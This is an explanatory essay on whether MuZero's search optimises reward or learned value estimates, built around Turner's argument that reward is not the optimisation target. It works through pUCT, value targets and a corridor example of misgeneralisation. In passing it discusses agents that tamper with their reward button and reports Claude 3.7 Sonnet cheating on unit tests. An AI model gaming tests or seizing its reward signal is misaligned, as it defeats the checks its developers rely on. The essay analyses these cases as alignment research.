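# What MuZero-style planners aim at: learned value estimates or reward

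## What is MuZero, and what does "reward is not the optimization target" claim?

MuZero is a game-playing program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and set record scores on Atari video games, without being given the rules of any of them. It chooses each move by searching through possible futures that a neural network generates and scores. MuZero uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

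In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that trained agents do not, in general, aim at reward, though it is natural to suppose that they do. Turner works on AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. MuZero is an awkward case for his argument because it plans explicitly and its plans include predicted rewards, but it receives no real reward while it plans.

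### Reward, value and planning

Suppose a robot tidies a building. Whenever it drops a piece of trash into a trash can, a person presses a button and the training program records a reward of 1. At every other step, the program records a reward of 0.

The *return* is the sum of future rewards, with later ones multiplied by higher powers of a discount factor γ: u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ and so on, where u₁ is the next reward. If the robot bins one item on the next step and another three steps after that, and γ is 0.9, the return is 1 + 0.9³, or about 1.73. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MuZero, sets γ to 0.997 for Atari games, so a point a hundred steps away counts for about 0.74. For board games it sets γ to 1, so a win counts the same however long it takes.

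A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks actions, such as "if there is trash in front of you, grab it". A *value function* gives the return to expect from each situation onward. A robot holding a soda can at the trash can is in a higher-value situation than a robot in an empty corridor, though neither is receiving any reward yet. In most modern systems, a neural network estimates these values, and v̂ stands for its estimate.

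The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treats rewards as primary and values as secondary, because values are only predictions of reward. But its agents choose actions based on estimated value, seeking the states with the highest value rather than the highest reward.

*Model-free* methods adjust the policy or the value estimates directly from what happened. Two of them, REINFORCE and PPO (proximal policy optimization), are "policy gradient" methods, which run the policy and then shift the network's weights to make the actions that preceded good returns more probable. A robot can learn this way without being able to predict where a corridor leads. *Model-based* methods use a model of the environment, which predicts the next situation and reward after an action. With a model, the robot can compare going left with going right before it moves.

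### From AlphaZero to MuZero

In *MuZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program's publication in *Nature*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) trace the program back to AlphaGo, the 2016 Go program. AlphaZero followed two years later and learned Go, chess and shogi from scratch. It planned using a simulator that contained the rules and a neural network that computed move probabilities and a value for a given position.

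AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to determine which position follows from a move, which moves are legal, and when the game is over. The search sometimes reached a finished game, at least near the end of play, and the program then used the simulator's true result instead of the network's estimate.

MuZero has no simulator, so Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a model with three connected functions to replace it. The first turns the observations (the board, or the recent Atari screens) into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate action and outputs the next hidden state and a predicted reward, r̂. The third takes any hidden state and outputs a policy and a value, v̂. Training only requires the hidden state to support accurate predictions of reward, value and policy, so it doesn't have to resemble a board.

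MuZero still receives the list of legal moves for the actual position, but not for the positions it generates during search. The search also doesn't treat finished games specially. It can continue past a checkmate into further generated positions, where the network has learned to keep predicting the same value. The search therefore no longer uses the true result, and every score in the tree is a prediction.

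MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the model-free program that had held the record. MuZero outscored R2D2 on 42 of the 57 games.

### Turner's two claims

Turner published his essay in July 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment theory first appears. In it, he makes one claim about agents and another about reward.

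The claim about agents is that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that mainly value their reward signal for its own sake.

Turner claims that reward is an input to a training procedure that changes the network, and not a measure of how good an outcome is, as a utility function would be. Pressing the robot's reward button makes some actions more probable in some situations, without informing the robot that tidy rooms are good. Over many updates, this builds up machinery for recognising trash, approaching it and gripping it. (Turner first wrote that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. He reworded this part in November 2022, having decided that this is not true of policy gradient methods in general.) De Font Reaulx describes a similar tension in work on reward in natural agents, where reward has to be simple enough to serve as an update signal but also has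 to be something the agent tries to achieve. Turner keeps only the first of these requirements.

To make the claim about agents testable, Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward. If the task were eating pizza, a reward optimizer would take the reward signal and skip the pizza. For the robot, the choice is between pressing the button with an empty gripper and binning trash while the button is disconnected. The definition depends only on choices, so an agent can meet it with no internal representation of reward and no search for reward. It also seems right, though Turner does not spell it out, that having a representation of reward and a search, as MuZero does, is not enough to make an agent a reward optimizer.

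Turner expects trained agents not to be reward optimizers because a reward strengthens the computations the network is running when it arrives. While the robot tidies, its network is processing wrappers and cans, not the button, so the update strengthens the computations that handle wrappers and cans. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to make this clearer. If the robot later comes to understand the button, it can foresee that pressing it would only train it to press it more, and that it would then bin less trash. A robot that steers toward binned trash therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

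Turner agrees that training selects for agents that get reward, but says it selects just as hard for anything that always accompanied the reward. For example, if an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people do not mainly pursue it. The argument shows that agents selected by reward don't necessarily pursue it, but not that reward-seeking is unlikely. Training still selected for getting reward, and Turner concedes that he can't rule out agents that strongly value it.

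Turner also answers a theoretical objection that is more relevant to value networks. Under certain conditions, some algorithms provably converge to the policy that earns the most reward. One of them, value iteration, keeps a table of values and repeatedly passes them backward from each state to its neighbours until they stop changing. If a drug on the far side of the world would yield an enormous reward, enough passes would raise the value of the first step toward the airport, and the agent would set off. Turner accepts the mathematics but denies that the conditions hold. An agent that tried every action at least once in the real world would soon destroy itself, so real agents do not explore that way. A reward the agent has never encountered can therefore affect a learned value estimate only through generalization from rewards it has encountered.

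Turner makes a full exception for AIXI, a theoretical ideal that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. He calls it "explicitly a reward-maximizer" and expects that it would take control of its own reward signal. He doesn't think this matters in practice, because he knows of no real system that approaches AIXI as it trains. But AIXI counts as a reward-maximizer because its rule for choosing actions includes expected reward. On paper, MuZero's rule looks rather similar, with a network's predictions in place of AIXI's exact expectations.

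### How far the essay reaches

In September 2023 Turner added a note at the top limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE. Taken alone, the note excludes MuZero.

The body of the essay is less restrictive. Turner says the choice of algorithm should not matter for his claim about reward, as long as the algorithm uses reward to compute its updates to the network. MuZero's training does, so the claim covers MuZero by his own criterion. He says the choice might matter for his claim about agents. He had thought about a few model-based setups and believed that the key lessons carry over, though the setup would substantially affect which values an agent acquires. He doesn't argue for this expectation, and the essay never works through a planner that searches over learned predictions. Turner discussed AlphaZero's search only in later comments.

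*Utility ≠ Reward* (Mikulik, 2019) distinguishes what a system was optimised *for* from what the system itself optimises. Evolution optimised humans for replication, but humans pursue families and legacies. Bottle caps are also a product of optimisation, but they don't pursue anything. Mikulik's example is an agent trained in mazes where the exit door is always red, and then moved to mazes with blue doors and red objects. The agent might find the blue door, break down and walk into walls, or competently head for the red objects. Its training reward would have been the same in all three cases.

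Mikulik argues that reward changes the policy between actions but plays no part in choosing any single action. On this view, the policy has no direct access to reward, so at best it pursues an internal stand-in, which may be inaccurate. MuZero's search fits this description exactly.

Still, lack of access to the actual reward is not enough on its own to support the argument. Any agent that acts before the outcome arrives lacks that access, including AIXI, which has only forecasts of reward when it picks an action. If AIXI is nonetheless a reward maximiser, then whether another agent is one depends on how closely its estimates track reward, and whether they still do so in situations that training did not cover.

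Some readers have taken Turner's essay to mean that trained systems will not seek reward. Olli Järviniemi praised the essay in a forum review for attacking the view that reward is the target *by definition*, but later worried that the review had encouraged people to read the essay as a prediction that systems won't seek reward. Järviniemi wrote that reward-seeking is entirely compatible with the essay's point and quite likely to occur, and gave the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model that had learned to cheat on the unit tests meant to check its code. It is debatable whether such cheating is reward-seeking or just a lazy way of doing the task. Järviniemi also complained in the review that "maximizing reward" is not well defined, because people mean several things by it.

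### Three senses of "aims at reward"

At least three of those meanings matter for MuZero.

1. *Training selected the agent by reward.* Rewards went into the updates that made the network what it is. This is a fact about the agent's history, and it holds of nearly everything that reinforcement learning produces, including a robot that runs on reflexes.
2. *The agent's planning objective is predicted reward.* The planning objective is the number by which a search ranks actions at the moment of choice. AIXI's planning objective is predicted reward by construction. A robot trained with PPO may have no planning objective at all, because to act it only needs to output action probabilities.
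3. *The agent would choose reward over the task.* This is Turner's reward optimizer. It concerns behaviour in situations where reward and task come apart, and training may never have included one.

People easily confuse claims about the training process with claims about the policy it produces. In a retrospective on his essay, Turner describes disagreeing with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, after a talk in which Bengio presented reinforcement learning as producing reward maximisers. A commenter suggested that Bengio had only meant that training searches for a high-reward policy, while Turner was talking about what the finished policy does. Turner was fairly sure Bengio had meant the finished policies, though he adds that Bengio later seemed to back down.

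A planner can have predicted reward as its planning objective and yet not be a reward optimizer. Suppose a tidying robot is rewarded by button presses and ranks its plans by how many presses it predicts. In training, every press followed a piece of trash going into the can. One day someone leaves the button within the robot's reach. If the network has learned that pressing the button produces the reward, the plan of pressing it gets a high score and the robot presses it. If the network has learned only to predict high reward when trash goes into the can, the same plan scores close to zero and the robot carries on tidying. The search is identical in both cases. The robot acts differently because the two networks make different predictions about this plan, even though their predictions matched on the training data.

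The dispute is over whether the number that MuZero's search maximises is better described as predicted reward or as a trained heuristic shaped by past rewards. If it is a heuristic, Turner's argument about policies would also apply to the value network. Nobody disputes that training selected MuZero by reward. Whether MuZero, given the choice, would take the reward and leave the task undone is a separate question.

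## What number does MuZero's search maximise when it picks an action?

To choose an action, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of simulated action sequences and averages their scores. These scores combine predicted rewards and predicted values. MuZero then plays, or at least favours, the action the search tried most often. The network's initial estimate of which actions are good also affects how often the search tries each one.

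### One pass through the tree

The search uses the three functions of MuZero's learned model. The *representation function*, h, computes the hidden state at the root of the tree, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). In Atari, h receives the last 32 screens and the 32 actions that led to them (Schrittwieser et al., appendix). It does not receive the rewards, though many games display the score on the screen.

From the root, the search uses the *dynamics function*, g, to simulate steps, (r̂, s′) = g(s, a), where s′ is the next hidden state. The *prediction function*, f, evaluates each state that g produces, (p, v̂) = f(s). The action probabilities, p, are the *policy prior*. In *MuZero Intuition* (2020), Julian Schrittwieser, the MuZero paper's lead author, compares them to a human player's first guess after glancing at the board.

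The search consists of many short passes, called simulations: 50 per decision in Atari and 800 in chess, shogi and Go. Each simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree until it reaches an action that no earlier simulation has tried. At every state on the way, it takes the action with the highest score under the *pUCT* rule:

Q̄(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here N(s,a) is the number of times the search has taken action a from state s, and N(s) is the total for all actions from that state. Q̄(s,a) is the average score of the lines found below the action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P(s,a) is the action's probability under the policy prior. The factor c is c₁ + log((N(s) + c₂ + 1)/c₂), with c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652. It rises only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations, so it is nearly constant.

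The second term is an exploration bonus. It is large for actions that the prior favours, shrinks each time the search takes the action, and grows slowly while the search takes other actions. The prior therefore strongly influences where the search goes early on, while the average scores matter more later.

When a simulation reaches an untried action, it calls g and f once each and adds the resulting state, called the *leaf*, to the tree. Many Go programs before AlphaGo judged a leaf by playing random moves from it to the end of the game. MuZero uses v̂ instead. *TransZero* (2025), which speeds up MuZero's search by expanding the tree in parallel, says this is because running every imagined line to its end is infeasible in complex environments.

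In the last phase, the *backup*, the search goes from the leaf back to the root. For each action on the path, it adds one to the visit count and includes the new score in the action's running average, Q. Recent planners based on MuZero keep this cycle of selection, expansion and backup. One of them, *OptionZero* (2025), can also plan with learned sequences of several actions.

### What an imagined line is worth

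A line that runs d steps from the root to a leaf gets this score:

r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γ^(d−1) r̂_d + γ^d v̂

The first d terms are the rewards that g predicts on the path to the leaf. The last term is the value network's estimate of the return from the leaf onward, discounted by d steps.

Suppose a search in Atari, where γ is 0.997, compares two sequences of three actions. Sequence A earns no points along the way but ends in a state with a higher estimate from the value network than the final state of sequence B. Sequence B earns two points straight away.

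| Line | Predicted rewards | Leaf value v̂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0 | 12.0 | 11.89 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | 9.5 | 11.41 |
| A, with a lower leaf value | 0, 0, 0 | 11.5 | 11.40 |

Since γ³ is about 0.991, line A scores 0.991 × 12.0, or 11.89. Line B scores 1 + 0.997 + 0.991 × 9.5, or 11.41. Line A wins because its lead of about 2.48 on discounted leaf value is larger than B's lead of about 2.00 on predicted reward.

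If the value network had rated A's leaf below about 11.52, the search would have preferred B. An error of 4% in that one output is therefore enough to reverse the preference, even though nothing in the game has changed. An error in the reward head, the part of the network that outputs r̂, could do the same. If the reward head had also predicted a point on line B's third step, B would have scored 12.41.

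The rescaling in the pUCT rule can magnify such small differences. Atari scores vary widely between games (the maximum in Pong is 21, while scores in Atlantis exceed a million), so the search maps the lowest average in the current tree to 0 and the highest to 1. If lines A and B were the two extremes, the half-point difference between them would become a difference of 1.

An action's Q is the mean score of all the lines found below it, not the best line's score. If lines A and B were the only lines below the same action, that mean would be 11.65. As the search continues, it spends more of its simulations on the better continuations, so the mean moves toward the best line's score.

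(Readers who check this against the MuZero paper will find that its printed update rule is off by one step. As printed, an action's average covers the rewards that come after the action but leaves out the reward for the action itself, so the first action of line B would lose its point. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, restate the rule with the reward included. So does the code for a later version of MuZero that handles chance events, which Mononofu (2022), in *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero*, adapted from the original: it scores an action by its own predicted reward plus γ times the average value of the state it leads to. The formula above agrees with both.)

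### How much of the score comes from the value network

In a game that pays one point at every step forever, the return is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or about 333 points when γ is 0.997. If the search goes d steps deep and all its predictions are right, the predicted rewards cover the first d steps and the leaf value covers the rest, accounting for a fraction γ^d of the return.

At a depth of five steps, that share is 0.997⁵, or about 98.5%. In Atari, MuZero chooses an action every fourth frame and the games run at 60 frames per second, so five steps last a third of a second. The reward head covers that time, and the value network covers everything after it.

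With 50 simulations, searching more deeply does not change the proportions much. Each simulation adds one state to the tree, so the search can reach at most 50 steps ahead, and only if every simulation extends the same line. Even then, the leaf value would account for 86% of the score. Predicted rewards would make up half the score only at a depth of about 231 steps.

These shares overstate how much the value network affects MuZero's choice of action, because the search compares actions and any value common to all the leaves cancels out. In the example above, the leaf value made up all of line A's score and more than 80% of line B's, but the two lines differed almost as much in predicted reward as in discounted leaf value. If one action wins a bonus within the next few steps and the others don't, and all of them lead to similar situations afterwards, the reward head's predictions determine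 the choice. The value network matters most when the actions differ mainly in their later consequences.

In board games, unlike Atari, the search relies on value estimates alone. Chess, shogi and Go give a reward only at the end: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Schrittwieser and colleagues treat all earlier rewards as zero and leave the reward-prediction term out of the training loss for these games, so the reward head is not trained. Since γ is 1 here, the score of an imagined line is v̂ at its leaf, with the sign reversed when the search evaluates it from the opponent's side. With 800 simulations per move, the search examines many more positions than it could in Atari, but it still averages the value network's estimates of them.

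In Atari, v̂ also differs slightly from a forecast of the average return. Schrittwieser and colleagues train the network on compressed returns to cope with the wide range of scores. For a positive return x, the compressed return is √(x + 1) − 1 + 0.001x, which is roughly a square root. The network outputs probabilities over 601 levels of compressed return. The program averages these levels, weighted by their probabilities, and then undoes the compression.

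Because the averaging comes first, v̂ underweights large but uncertain returns. Suppose a state leads to either 0 or 100 points with equal probability. The expected return is 50, but a network that had learned these odds perfectly from full returns would give a v̂ of only about 30. The gap disappears when the return is certain, and it may be small in Atari, where the games are close to deterministic. Still, the planning objective would not be exactly expected return even if training had worked perfectly.

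### When the game ends inside the tree

Suppose one of the candidate moves in a chess position is checkmate. AlphaZero uses its simulator to detect the mate, stops the line there and backs up a win. MuZero backs up its value estimate v̂ for the hidden state after the move, perhaps 0.97, and a later simulation may continue past the mate. Schrittwieser and colleagues prepare the network for this by treating finished games as *absorbing states* during training, where every further action leads back to the same state, but the search itself does not force the value to stay the same.

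MuZero has no list of legal moves below the root of its search tree. It relies on the policy prior to keep illegal moves out, because the network soon learns to give very low probability to moves that never occur in its training games. In principle, a line in the tree could still get a good score through an illegal move.

MuZero's averages consist entirely of estimates, even one move before mate. AlphaZero's consist almost entirely of estimates in the middle of a game, because few of its lines reach a finished position. Near the end, they mix estimates with true results, and the value network would contribute nothing in a position where every line runs to the end of the game.

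### Why the highest score does not always win

After the last simulation, MuZero chooses by visit count. It plays action a with probability

N(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/T)

where N(a) is the number of times the search took the action from the root and T is a *temperature*. In Atari, T is 1 for the first 500,000 training steps, so the program plays each action in proportion to its visits. It then falls to 0.5, and to 0.25 for the last 250,000 steps. The lower the temperature, the more reliably the program plays the most-visited action.

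The most-visited action need not be the one with the highest score. Suppose action X has an average score of 0.8 after rescaling and action Y has 0.6, but the policy prior gives X a probability of 10% and Y 90%. For simplicity, assume also that the averages stay fixed during the search.

Under the pUCT rule, the search at first visits Y almost every time because Y's bonus is much larger. After 50 simulations, it has visited X 18 times and Y 32 times. Although X has the higher score, MuZero would then play Y 64% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 91% of the time at 0.25. X has as many visits as Y only after roughly 100 simulations. After 800, X has about 640 of the visits.

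Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what the visit counts are approximating. Let y be a set of probabilities for the available actions. The share of visits that each action receives comes close to the y that maximises

Σ_a y(a)Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first term is the average score the program would get by choosing actions with probabilities y. Maximising this term alone would put all the probability on the action with the highest Q. The second term penalises moving away from the policy prior, P, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_a P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)). This divergence is zero when y equals the prior and grows without limit as y approaches zero for any action the prior allows. Such a penalty is called a *regulariser* in machine learning, hence the description of the search as regularised policy optimisation.

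The weight on the penalty is λ = c√N / (|A| + N), where N is the number of simulations through the state and |A| is the number of actions. λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. In the example with X and Y, it falls from about 0.17 after 50 simulations to about 0.045 after 800, which is why the prior can outweigh the difference in scores after 50 simulations but not after 800.

Grill and colleagues describe the pUCT rule as a handcrafted heuristic. It wasn't designed to solve this problem, but they prove two things about it. If visit counts could change continuously, the rule would pick the action whose extra visits raise the regularised objective fastest. The rule also always picks an action whose current share of visits is no larger than its share in the exact solution. Each simulation adds a visit to the chosen action, so the counts follow the solution as it changes.

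How closely the visit shares follow the exact solution depends on the number of simulations. If that solution stays fixed, the error in any action's share is at most (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N) for |A| actions and N simulations. With 50 simulations, this bound is less than 0.02 for two actions but 0.25 for the full set of 18 Atari actions, which is fairly loose.

Grill and colleagues built a version of a scaled-down MuZero that used the exact solution instead of the visit counts when searching, learning and acting. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, it did much better than the original with 5 simulations per move, where so few whole-number counts can't represent the solution well. From about 24 simulations onward, the two performed similarly. At 50 simulations, using the exact solution only for learning or only for acting made no noticeable difference. So at the usual number of simulations, the formula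 seems to describe, at least approximately, what MuZero's choice at the root maximises in Atari.

The prior improves the search's choices as well as saving time. Hamrick and colleagues tested something close to a plain maximum, using a breadth-first search that ignored the prior, kept the best score under each action rather than the average, and played the action with the highest score. Performance fell sharply, even when a perfect simulator replaced the learned model and left the value network as the only learned part of the search. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, this search did substantially worse than the policy prior alone. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value network makes larger errors on actions the prior considers unlikely, which a search without the prior also tries.

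The learned model has a similar weakness. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared searches guided by MuZero's prior with searches that gave every action equal prior probability, using a pole-balancing task. The guided searches stayed on action sequences where the model predicted reward more accurately. The penalty in the regularised objective therefore partly makes up for errors in the scores by keeping the search near behaviour that was well covered in the network's training.

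### The absence of real reward

Training adjusts the policy prior to match the visit counts of earlier searches, so the penalty for departing from it favours the kind of choices the program has made before. The penalty involves no prediction of reward, which makes it hard to call MuZero's planning objective "predicted reward" without qualification. Predicted reward and value make up the first term of the objective, but the second term, the penalty, can outweigh them at a budget of 50 simulations.

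The first term contains no real reward either, since r̂ and v̂ are both outputs of the trained network. The only other quantities are constants the designers chose, such as γ and c₁. If someone froze the weights of a trained MuZero and disconnected the reward signal, its searches would produce the same scores and it would choose its moves in the same way.

Suppose someone changed the rules of chess so that giving checkmate lost the game, and updated AlphaZero's simulator to match. Its value network would still score positions by the old rules, but the search would back up a loss whenever a line reached mate, so AlphaZero would avoid the mating moves it could see. MuZero would keep giving checkmate until further training changed its network.

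## Does training make the value network a prediction of reward or a habit shaped by reward?

Training fits the value network's output to returns, so the network is a fairly literal prediction of reward in the situations that training covers. But the training loss doesn't determine how the network computes its output, and two networks with the same loss can give completely different outputs in situations that training didn't cover. MuZero therefore differs from the policy-gradient agents Turner had in mind because its value network is fit to returns, but a version of his argument still applies because different networks can achieve that fit in different ways.

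### What the three outputs learn to match

Only one of the MuZero network's three outputs, the value, learns to match returns, and in Atari it does so only partly.

Training uses stored games. The program picks a moment t in a game, feeds the observations up to t into the representation function, and then runs the dynamics function forward for K = 5 steps along the actions MuZero actually took. The network receives no new screens or boards along the way. At each step k it outputs a policy prior p and a value v̂, and from the first action onward also a predicted reward r̂. Schrittwieser and colleagues add up the errors in all of these:

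l(θ) = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, r̂ₖ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, v̂ₖ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the last term penalises large weights. The other terms compare each output with its own target:

| Output | Target in chess, shogi and Go | Target in Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward, r̂ | none | u, the reward the game actually paid |
| Policy prior, p | π, the search's visit counts as shares | π, the search's visit counts as shares |
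| Value, v̂ | z, the final result of the game | z, ten observed rewards plus a later search value |

The target for the policy prior does not include reward. Training also adjusts the dynamics and representation functions to reduce the errors, because every output after the first step depends on both functions.

In full, the value target in Atari is

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀

where νₜ₊₁₀ is the average score at the root of the search tree that MuZero built ten steps later. This is *bootstrapping*: training an estimate partly on a later estimate. In a game that pays one point at every step forever, where the true return is about 333, the ten observed rewards contribute about 9.9. The other 97% of the target comes from ν, which the network and the search produced themselves.

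The target is less circular than it sounds. Suppose the network starts by predicting 0 everywhere and fits each round of targets perfectly, ignoring the rewards predicted during search. It predicts 9.9 after one round and 19.4 after two, because ten more observed rewards are added to the earlier estimate. It passes half the true return after 24 rounds and 90% after 77. Each round keeps 97% of the previous error, so a bad estimate fades slowly, but the observed rewards alone determine the value the predictions converge to.

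In board games, the value target z is the game's final result, so MuZero needs no bootstrapping. The value estimates that make up every score in its chess search are therefore trained entirely on real results.

In later versions of MuZero, the value target depends less on the rewards in the stored game. A variant called Reanalyze repeats the search on old games with the newest weights. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the observations and actions stay the same while the targets change. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, developed this into MuZero Unplugged, which can learn entirely from another program's recorded games. For a set of simulated robot-control tasks, they left observed rewards out of the value target and trained v̂ for each state directly on the search's value for that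 state.

With this target, real reward reaches the value network only through the reward head. Observed rewards train r̂, the search adds up r̂ along its imagined lines, and v̂ learns to match the result. (The method could not work for MuZero's chess program, which has no trained reward head. Nothing in the target would depend on who won.)

On 57 Atari games, with 20 million frames of experience per game, training on search values gave a median score of 115% of a human tester's. Training on five observed rewards plus a later value estimate gave 127%, even though 99.5% of the targets came from reanalysed games, whose recorded actions no longer matched what the improved program would do. Observed rewards seem to help even when the search could supply the whole target, though this is only one comparison, made with one amount of data.

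### How reward enters the update

Turner's argument suits the policy gradient well. Suppose REINFORCE tries action a in situation s and the return that follows is G. It then changes the weights by an amount proportional to

G · ∇log π(a|s)

The second factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make the action more probable. The return G scales the step, and a negative return reverses it. No part of the network has to output G or anything resembling it.

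MuZero's value loss in board games is the squared error (z − v̂)². Up to a factor of 2, its gradient is (v̂ − z)∇v̂, and training moves the weights the opposite way, in proportion to

(z − v̂) · ∇v̂

Here ∇v̂ is the direction that raises the value estimate v̂, and z is the target for that estimate. The update is zero when v̂ equals z.

If the tidying robot has just earned a return of 1.73, REINFORCE makes its recent actions more probable. Training a value network moves its estimate toward 1.73. The estimate rises if it was 1.2, stays the same if it was 1.73, and falls if it was 2.5, even though the robot earned reward.

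Adding 100 to every return leaves the policy gradient unchanged on average, because the extra pushes toward different actions cancel out. But the value network must learn to output numbers that are 100 higher. The value network therefore records how much reward actions earn, which a policy doesn't need to do.

(In Atari the loss is a cross-entropy over the 601 levels of compressed return, so the formula above does not apply exactly. The update still compares the network's output with a target, pushing each level's probability toward its target probability and stopping when they match.)

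The value network differs from the case in Turner's original argument mainly because the return is also the target for the network's output. His term "cognition-updater" describes the return G in the REINFORCE formula well, but it leaves out this second role. PPO usually trains a value network in much the same way, but only to make its policy updates less noisy, so the finished agent can act from the policy alone. MuZero still uses its value network to rank actions after training.

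MuZero's policy prior doesn't fit the REINFORCE formula either. Its update pushes p toward the search's visit counts, so reward affects the prior only by changing those counts. The prior can still be largely a habit, because it learns to favor the actions the search visited most, whether or not they were good.

v̂ also estimates the return from MuZero's own play, not the best return available. If the program regularly failed to win a certain kind of winning endgame, its value network would learn to rate that endgame poorly, and the low rating would be a correct forecast. Some of the play is also out of date. In Atari, the original program trains on its most recent 125,000 sequences of 200 moves, so even late in training the data includes games by slightly older versions. Schrittwieser and colleagues acknowledge in the MuZero Unplugged paper that multi-step targets can suffer from this mismatch,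 but they found that the benefit of using observed rewards seemed to outweigh the harm.

### What the loss leaves open

A loss constrains the network's outputs in the states where training supplies a target. It doesn't specify which features of the state the network should use to compute those outputs.

For example, suppose a robot moves along a corridor of seven cells, numbered from left to right, with a prize in cell 7. Stepping onto the prize gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, a cell d steps from the prize has a value of 0.9^(d−1), so cell 6 is worth 1, cell 5 is worth 0.9 and cell 4 is worth 0.81.

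Two value networks learn this task. Network P computes the robot's distance from the prize, and network E computes its distance from the right-hand end. The prize is always at the right-hand end, so both networks give the correct value in every cell. Their value loss and the factor (z − v̂) are therefore zero, and further training on the value loss changes neither network.

Now someone moves the prize to cell 1 and puts the robot in cell 4. If the robot's search looks one step ahead, it scores each move as 0.9 times the value of the cell it leads to, because neither move earns an immediate reward.

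| Move from cell 4 | Score with network P | Score with network E |
|---|---|---|
| Left, to cell 3 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Right, to cell 5 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The robot goes left and eventually gets the prize with network P, but goes right, toward an empty cell, with network E. In both cases, the search maximises what anyone reading the training code would call predicted return.

A network could also output a mixture of the two, w times P's estimate plus (1 − w) times E's, and its value loss would be zero for any w. The robot would head for the prize if w were above one half and for the empty end if it were below. The penalty on large weights might break the tie, but it would favour whichever feature the network can compute with smaller weights, which depends on how the prize and the walls look on the screen.

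The reward head has the same ambiguity, and training may resolve it differently there. Suppose the reward head has learned that touching the prize gives reward, while the value network has learned E. The robot walks right until it reaches cell 6. Stepping into cell 7 now scores 0, because the reward head predicts no reward there and the value network gives the end cell a value of 0, as it did when episodes ended there. Stepping back to cell 5 scores 0.81, so the robot steps back. From cell 5, cell 6 again scores higher than cell 4 (0.90 against 0.73). The robot moves back and forth between cells 5 and 6 indefinitely and never reaches the prize at the other end of the corridor, even though its reward head is perfectly accurate.

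The corridor example is like Turner's, in which the goal was always the only red object, but it uses a value network instead of a policy. Researchers can run much the same test on real networks with CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is always at the far right during training.

The problem comes from the training data, not from regression. If the prize had sometimes been in cell 1 during training, network E would have output 0.73 in cell 3 against a target of 0.9, and the loss would have corrected the error. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that the reward head has a similar limit, because the network can't learn the right reward for an action that never appears in the recorded games. Turner's answer to the convergence theorems relied on the same limit.

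It's hard to say whether network E should be called a habit. It outputs a forecast of return, and that forecast was correct in every training episode. But in the changed corridor it works like a habit, sending the robot to where the reward used to be.

An experiment with MuZero Unplugged suggests that, in practice too, the value target doesn't fully determine what a value network learns. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained several networks on the same recorded Atari games with the same kind of value target, but varied other parts of the training. They then had each network choose the action that led to the highest value one step ahead.

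The median score was 105% when the model was unrolled for one step during training, on a scale where random play scores 0. Unrolling it for five steps in training raised the score to 159%, although the test still used only one step. The score rose to 240% when the policy prior also learned from search results instead of the recorded actions, although the test did not use the policy prior. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the additional training tasks improved the internal representation that the outputs share. If so, what the value network learns depends partly on losses unrelated to return. The experiment measured only how well the networks played, not which features they used.

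### Models that only have to get values right

The same freedom extends to the learned model. *Value equivalence* is the theory of what a model like MuZero's has to get right, and what it can get wrong without harm. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, state it using the *Bellman operator* of a policy π, which turns one guess about values, v, into another:

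T_π v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

For a state s, T_π v is the reward for taking one step in the real environment using policy π, plus the discounted guess for the next state s′. T̃_π v is the same calculation done in the learned model. The model is value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of guesses if the two results agree in every state, for every policy and guess in those sets.

The test becomes stricter as the sets of policies and guesses grow, and only a perfect model of the environment passes for all policies and all possible guesses. In the seven-cell corridor with two actions, 84 numbers fully specify the transition probabilities. If the rewards are known, requiring value equivalence for two independent policies and three independent guesses can still leave up to 56 of those 84 dimensions unconstrained.

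This freedom helps when a model is too small to represent its whole environment. In tests on small navigation, catching and pole-balancing tasks, Grimm and colleagues found that models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when they restricted the models' capacity.

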